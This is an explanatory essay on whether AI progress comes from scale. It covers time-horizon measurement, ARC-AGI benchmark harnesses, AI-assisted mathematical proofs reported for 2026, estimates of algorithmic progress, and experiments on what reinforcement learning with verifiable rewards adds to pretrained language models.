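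But the size of the returns depends on the unit used to measure them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike Celsius, no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can strictly say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

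The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because METR then had few tasks that the model couldn't do. The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. Some of these changes moved the horizons substantially, one by a factor of 2.3, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

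METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's new tests include some work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

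Even a perfect measure of horizons couldn't show that scale caused the growth. METR plots horizons against release dates, and each new model usually combines more pretraining with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolding. To separate these causes, researchers need to hold one constant. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks still rose at about half the rate of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent of that rate. For open-weight reasoning models, then, roughly half the recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the strongest closed models.

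## Did recent breakthroughs come from scale alone?

Ivanov's comparison uses average scores on many benchmarks. Another way to judge the role of scale is to take the things critics said would need new ideas, see which of them AI systems can now do, and ask what changed.

### The mistakes of 2022

Early in 2020, Marcus published a list of GPT-2's mistakes. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, GPT-2 answered that Peter didn't love her. When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 that summer. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the old questions on newer models. GPT-3 correctly answered many of the questions GPT-2 had failed, and the latest version of GPT-3 correctly answered many that the original version had failed. In his essay, "My Bet: AI Size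 Solves Flubs", Alexander expected the pattern to continue.

Recent breakthroughs came only partly from scale. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI improved GPT-3 in 2022 largely by training it further to follow instructions.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had never claimed to have proof that scaling would fail. He argued that if systems still make basic mistakes after such enormous spending, researchers should seriously consider other approaches. He pointed to BIG-bench, a new collection of over 200 tests, whose 442 authors had concluded that some progress would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone".

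One such approach was simply to have models write out their reasoning before answering. That October, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried it on 23 BIG-bench tasks on which models had done worse than the average person. Google's PaLM beat the average person on 10 of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. The improvement came from an idea rather than an increase in scale, but the approach did little for small models.

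Alexander and Marcus disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Alexander put the chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift at 60 per cent, and Marcus put it at 90. They were further apart on whether AGI would need explicit symbols, with Alexander at 34 per cent and Marcus at 80. Marcus accepted bets on both questions, but nobody can settle the bets until people agree that AGI has arrived.

He also said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if GPT-10 were "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", and could answer subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films. No company has built that model. Developers added reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools along the way, but that doesn't prove that a giant GPT-3 without them would have failed.

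### Three ARC benchmarks

GPT-4.5 came closest to a test of pretraining alone, because OpenAI gave it far more pretraining than GPT-4o but did not train it to reason at length. On ARC-AGI-1, the original set of Chollet's grid puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, GPT-4o about 5 per cent and GPT-4.5 about 10 per cent. The released version of o3, which had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scored 53 per cent. An earlier preview of o3, which OpenAI trained partly on ARC's public puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much test-time compute.

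On these puzzles, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped far more than additional pretraining. That is strong evidence against the 2020 version of the scale claim, at least for this kind of problem.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has twice replaced them with harder ones:

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3 preview, 87.5% (December 2024) |
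| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% or 100% (November 2026) |

The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses. A harness is the scaffolding that shows the model each state of a game and passes its moves back. Its effect became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI asked why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to memory.

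The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, these two changes raised the model's score in OpenAI's tests from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

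ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The model probably used some of the extra computation to work out again what it had already worked out. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

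Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right to credit the harness. Under ARC Prize's own harness, scores still rose from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra within months. The adapter didn't supply the rules or goals of any game, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would play badly too. The adapted score is the better guide to what the whole system can do, but the standard score is better for comparing companies. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent.

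### What small systems can do on ARC

People with very little compute have also made progress on the puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, nearly nine times GPT-4o's score on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters that reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

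Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best neural system, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. They say this shows that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

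The best entries in the 2026 competition did much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code.

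Frieder's system solves most of ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-3 solved none of the easier ARC-AGI-1. A larger number of parameters can't explain the improvement, because the system's language model has 176 billion, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. The newer model probably had much more training data, so scale in that sense may still matter. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many choices in design, training and inference (running the trained model) rather than to any single component.

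### The Brundage bet

ARC puzzles are short and artificial. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet about more ordinary achievements with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write short biographies without inventing facts
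- learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. With those stakes, Brundage breaks even on average only if AI has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding.

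The bet is still open. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. The mathematical results from later that autumn strengthen the case that AI can do the last task, since Claude has now turned very long proofs of its own into code that a computer can check. The judges could still decide that this isn't the same as handling any proof in the literature. Marcus needs only three failures to win, and two of them might be the books and screenplays.

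But the bet is a poor test of whether scale is enough, because it doesn't restrict how an AI does the tasks. If a network succeeded with the help of symbolic tools, Marcus would lose $2,000 even though the result would support his view of how to build AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the prime numbers never stray far from a standard estimate of how many there are:

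$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. Here π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, li(*x*) is the estimate, and the π on the right is the usual 3.14. Up to a trillion, the estimate is 38,263 too high out of about 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis guarantees an error below about 1.1 million.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on what each of them contributed. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together on a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real one. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude surprised him dozens of times. For example, the simplified problem had led them to consider repeating an operation called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetrical function into another.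 Claude suggested repeating it √*X* times for a sum of length *X*.

His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so he may have built partly on another company's AI.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release. But he argued that it depended on four things that are hard to find together elsewhere: an exceptional mathematician, the symbolic proof checker Lean, a huge library of mathematics written for Lean, and a field where computers can check answers.

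He is right about the mathematician. In an earlier attempt at a related but easier question, people did little more than encourage Claude, according to Scientific American. Claude tried 650 unsuccessful ideas and directed 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for those approaches to reach the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof took a different route. The comparison suggests that his guidance mattered, though he may also have had a stronger model.

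The proof checker, Lean, can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones and fill in some routine steps, but it doesn't come up with a strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis. It matters because it catches mistakes in a proof that takes up 17 million lines. Even one error in every 100,000 lines would leave 170 errors, any of which could invalidate the proof. With Lean, Claude could find and repair them.

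According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the Lean community checked the next day that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis and that the proof didn't exploit a bug in Lean, among other things. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the checkers used several independent programs.

The library, mathlib, contains over two million lines that people wrote over many years. The proof is eight times as long, so Claude and Alpöge had to add far more formal mathematics than the library contained. Claude probably relied more on the human mathematics in its training data than on mathlib. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

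Marcus also called the proof inelegant because it was 250,000 pages long, and wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in it. The page count came from Alpöge's announcement. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted a day after Marcus's post that the number was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. According to the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge expected the proof to become far simpler very soon. The letter had also described several new ideas, so Marcus was too quick to play them down.

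Marcus is right that no program can confirm a business plan or a diagnosis the way Lean confirms a proof, and this is his best point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts a similar limit. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". But Yudkowsky thinks that includes making better AI, so he finds the limit far less reassuring than Marcus does.

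Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an impressive feat of brute force that didn't lead to much else. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, answer legal questions and play unfamiliar games.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The result that least fits Marcus's account came the month before. In a problem called 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. One condition might be "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices.

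*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the conjecture that the worst cases always take exponential time or, more precisely, that no method solves every case in time $2^{o(n)}$. Here *n* is the number of variables, and $o(n)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than *n*, such as $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 variables, a method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would need $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$.

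Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with a method that also counts the solutions. An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". It produced 14 million tokens of output, which is about as much text as a hundred novels, or roughly a millionth of the text used to train Llama 3. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

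AI also wrote the formal proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the Lean proof was "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the ...".

This shows that an AI can make a major discovery without a mathematician like Alpöge to guide it. It had plenty of indirect human help, since the paper cites 92 earlier works and people had spent decades defining the problem, but so does any mathematician who makes a discovery. OpenAI's October release offers broader evidence. Torres cites a report in the magazine Quanta that it contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

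The refutation matters to theory but has no immediate practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm for the problem does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. The result also leaves open whether 3-SAT has a truly fast method, so it doesn't overturn the assumption behind van Rooij's proof.

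### What went into each result

| Ingredient | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Riemann hypothesis | 3-SAT, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, amount undisclosed | Yes, amount undisclosed | Yes, amount undisclosed |
| Reinforcement learning | Part of OpenAI's usual training, details undisclosed | Part of Anthropic's usual training, details undisclosed | Part of Anthropic's usual training, details undisclosed |
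| Test-time compute | $17,000–$19,000 with the adapter | Weeks of work, no published total | 14 million output tokens |
| Tools | Game controls | Lean and mathlib | Lean for the formal proof, role in the search unclear |
| Scaffolding | Adapter that preserves reasoning | Few public details | Few public details |
| People | None during play | Alpöge guided the approach | None for the core algorithm |

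The undisclosed details would matter most to the argument. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's research model is mainly a larger Claude with more reinforcement learning or depends on a new training method. In the first case, the 3-SAT result would strongly support the broad version of the scale claim. In the second, critics could fairly say that scale alone was not enough.

Anthropic says that it and OpenAI refuted the hypothesis independently, and the two companies announced their results on the same day. This makes it more likely that the results came from something both companies had, rather than depending on one company's secret idea. They might still share unpublished ideas, since researchers often move between laboratories.

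### Compute or better algorithms?

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to measure the overall contribution of ideas by comparing over 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to more compute, and the rest to better algorithms.

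Ho's results implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over the period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the algorithms responsible for this gain. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had helped. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that other known innovations contributed less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

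They found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. As compute grows, a transformer's loss falls faster. If reducible loss is proportional to $C^{-a}$ for a transformer and $C^{-b}$ for an LSTM, where *C* is compute, the transformer's advantage in efficiency grows as

$$C^{\,a/b - 1}$$

With hypothetical exponents of 0.05 and 0.04, the advantage grows as the fourth root of compute, so using 10,000 times as much compute makes it ten times as large. The transformer would look like a modest improvement in a university laboratory's experiments but an enormous one in a company's largest training run.

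When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for such effects, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Their result is a measured example of what Davidson later described with invented numbers. It also makes Ho's division of credit less meaningful, because much of the transformer's benefit appeared only when companies spent more on compute. The transformer's large share favours scale in the debate since 2020, because Marcus and Alexander were arguing about what would happen after its invention, and most later improvements to pretraining seem to have been much smaller.

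But those studies measure how well models predict text, so they give little evidence about reinforcement learning, tools or scaffolding. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after its main training and converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have achieved the same gain. On the tasks they helped with, most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although they usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gain from preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is a later example of this kind of improvement.

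### Why both sides claim these results

The recent breakthroughs did not come from scale alone if scale means only training a larger network to predict text. Every one of these systems used more than that, and pretraining alone did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. But hardly anyone who defends scale now means only pretraining. If scale also includes reinforcement learning and test-time compute, most of the known ingredients are forms of scale, and the laboratories can count the results as successes for scale.

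Marcus can claim recent breakthroughs as support for his view because the systems behind them use symbols. For example, ARC Prize found that in its notes on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". It also resembles the paradigm shift he described in 2022, in which a language model would be one part of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements.

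Supporters of scale can answer that nobody programmed the rules or the shorthand. OpenAI trained a network, and the network learned to write symbols when they were useful. Sutton had recommended this approach in "The Bitter Lesson". On this view, Marcus was right that machines would need symbols but wrong that researchers would have to design a special mechanism for them.

That answer works better for ARC than for mathematics, where people built both Lean and mathlib. A fair test would be to give the same model a hard problem with and without a proof checker, using the same amount of compute. If it did nearly as well without one, human-designed symbols would matter much less than Marcus thinks. Anthropic and OpenAI could run this test, but neither has published such a comparison for these results.

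## Does reward teach new abilities or bring out learned ones?

An automatic checker such as Lean can help train a model as well as check its finished work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that pass. Nearly everyone accepts that this raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model abilities it lacked after pretraining or only makes it use existing abilities more reliably. New abilities would be much stronger support for the argument in "Reward is enough".

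### How the training works

The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

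Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right solutions slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, then moves on to new problems.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this method. Every token in a solution gets the same score, so an excellent idea gets a failing score if an arithmetic mistake follows it. And if all 16 solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method can only help with problems the model solves at least occasionally.

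### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question.

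On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Its solutions also became much longer, although the researchers had not asked for that. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often.

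DeepSeek called this "pure reinforcement learning", but that describes only the training after pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for this stage at 3.75 per cent of that used for pretraining. Before this stage began, the model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which almost certainly included many solved mathematics problems and examples of people correcting their own mistakes.

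Without pretraining, there would have been almost nothing for reward to reinforce in R1-Zero, because an untrained network that picks tokens at random would almost never write a correct answer. R1-Zero is good evidence that a pretrained model can develop long, careful reasoning without demonstrations written to teach it, but it isn't evidence that reward alone is enough. The learner that Silver's company plans to build without human data would be a much better test of that claim.

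### Can the original model already do it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked what the original models could do if they had many attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

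$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt will usually fail if it tries once. Over 256 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent.

The team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Most were versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment the researchers trained the smallest of these themselves, then tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

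| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve when allowed multiple attempts. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

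AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of attempts could get some right by luck. Yue's team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. For five of six such problems that the original model had answered correctly, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The evidence that reinforcement learning fails to help a model solve new problems is stronger than the evidence that it makes the model lose ones it could already solve. Yue's team also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and with three of them the share of problems solved within 256 attempts stayed level or rose very slightly. Researchers still often complain that training narrows the range of a model's solutions. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these solutions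 often collapse onto a few lines of reasoning, and it inserts words during training to push the model towards others.

Yue's team found that a model could gain new abilities by distillation, or training on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model they tested solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. This result challenges "Reward is enough" because imitation extended what a model could do in these experiments, while reward did not.

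### When reliability becomes a new ability

Pass@k is a generous test of what a model can already do. A student who answered a question correctly once in 256 attempts, and couldn't tell which attempt was right, would not pass an exam. Yue's team says the measure is meant to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical value, and acknowledges that with an extremely large number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution.

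That concession matters more for longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the task about 35 per cent of the time. The model can now do a task that was practically impossible for it before, even though training taught it no step that it couldn't already do.

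This may be why Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) states that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible that no amount of test-time compute had achieved before, and gives many of METR's software tasks as examples. Each of Yue's problems needed a single written answer. Yue's team suggested that agents which act, see the result and try again might learn things that its models had not. The team's largest model was also far smaller than those that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the same comparison for those models.

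### Random rewards

Perhaps the strangest evidence for the view that reward only brings out existing abilities comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless, and tested it on a standard set of 500 problems called MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
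|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing; a coin toss decided | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the improvement. Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to the model's habit of working through problems in Python code, which it had no way to run. The model was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. Training with meaningless rewards increased the share of answers that contained code from 65 per cent to over 90.

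A model trained with GRPO on random rewards drifts towards what it usually does, even though such rewards should push each habit up as often as down. The drift comes from a limit that GRPO usually places on how much one update can change a token's probability, for example 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it, because no probability can exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones.

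This helps only if what the model usually does is right. For Qwen it might have been, because the model had evidently seen many of the test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a set published later.

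Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its arithmetic. With correct rewards, the model also exceeded the team's estimate of the original model's ceiling. But the team generally treats success within 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling, which is much easier to exceed than Yue's ceiling of success within 256 attempts.

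Shao's own results suggest the same thing. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. But on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data was collected, meaningless rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo, an open American model, mostly gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse.

Memorised problems may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training on data that is probably new to Qwen, and finds that random rewards mostly change how varied a model's answers are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Whatever the cause, the random-reward results are a reason to distrust gains that appear only on Qwen and old benchmarks, but they are poor evidence about accurate rewards, which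 did better than random ones in nearly every fair comparison.

### Experiments that control pretraining

Outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model's ability is new, because they don't know what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating both the models and the training data themselves. (Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University is not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) The team trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as working out how many animals a zoo has from a chain of clues. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The team then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

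On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved the model's first attempt but not its results within 128 attempts, as in Yang Yue's study. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could solve only sometimes, raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the original model had almost always failed. The largest improvement was 42 per cent. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't produce such gains.

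In a second experiment, the team changed the setting of the problems, for example from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to the new setting when problems in that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. When they made up 1 per cent, all of them very simple, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

Zhang's experiment is the best evidence that reward can extend what a model can do, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. It also explains much of the disagreement. Yang Yue's team mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly, so reinforcement learning had little to add. However, the new ability in Zhang's experiment was combining familiar operations in longer chains. Zhang's models were thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and the study does not show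 that reward could have taught them a new operation.

If the useful problems are those just beyond a model's reach, developers can keep replacing them with harder ones as it improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within many attempts, and repeating the selection during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the right sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Enough rounds of this could produce large gains from a modest start, much as AlphaZero improved by always playing an opponent of its own strength.

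### One bit after thousands of tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord doubts that reward can teach a model much, because it carries so little information. In pretraining, a model learns roughly 3 bits from each token for most of the run. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and reaches that maximum only if the model had an even chance of passing. At a 1 per cent chance, the average is about 0.08 bits. An attempt might take 10,000 tokens for a mathematics problem or a million for a long software task, so pretraining provides tens of thousands to millions of times more information per token.

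Each token in reinforcement learning also takes more computing resources than a token in pretraining, because a model can process existing text far more efficiently than it can write new text token by token (*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, 2026).

DeepSeek's figures show that a model can improve greatly with little information from rewards. R1-Zero produced 10,400 × 32 × 16 solutions, or about 5.3 million. Marking each one right or wrong gives at most 5.3 million bits. That is about 0.7 megabytes, the size of a long novel in plain text. With those marks and a simple reward for format, the model went from solving about one AIME problem in six to more than three in four.

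One explanation is that these bits are unusually valuable. Ord himself notes that most of what a model learns from a web page is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. A reward indicates whether the model's own way of working succeeded. Choosing the best of 1,000 methods the model already knows takes only about 10 bits, however complicated the methods are. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) makes the related point that a model learning from its own attempts can discover strategies for itself instead of only copying a teacher's solutions.

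This reply defends reinforcement learning but also limits what can be claimed for it. A few megabytes of information from rewards can be enough to select and combine skills, but not to encode a language or the facts of organic chemistry. An agent can get past this limit if it learns from more than the reward. AlphaZero got only one result per game, but its search also gave it a better move to aim for on every turn. Sutton's agent would learn from everything it observes. The small amount of information in a reward is therefore more a problem for how laboratories train language models than for the 2021 hypothesis.

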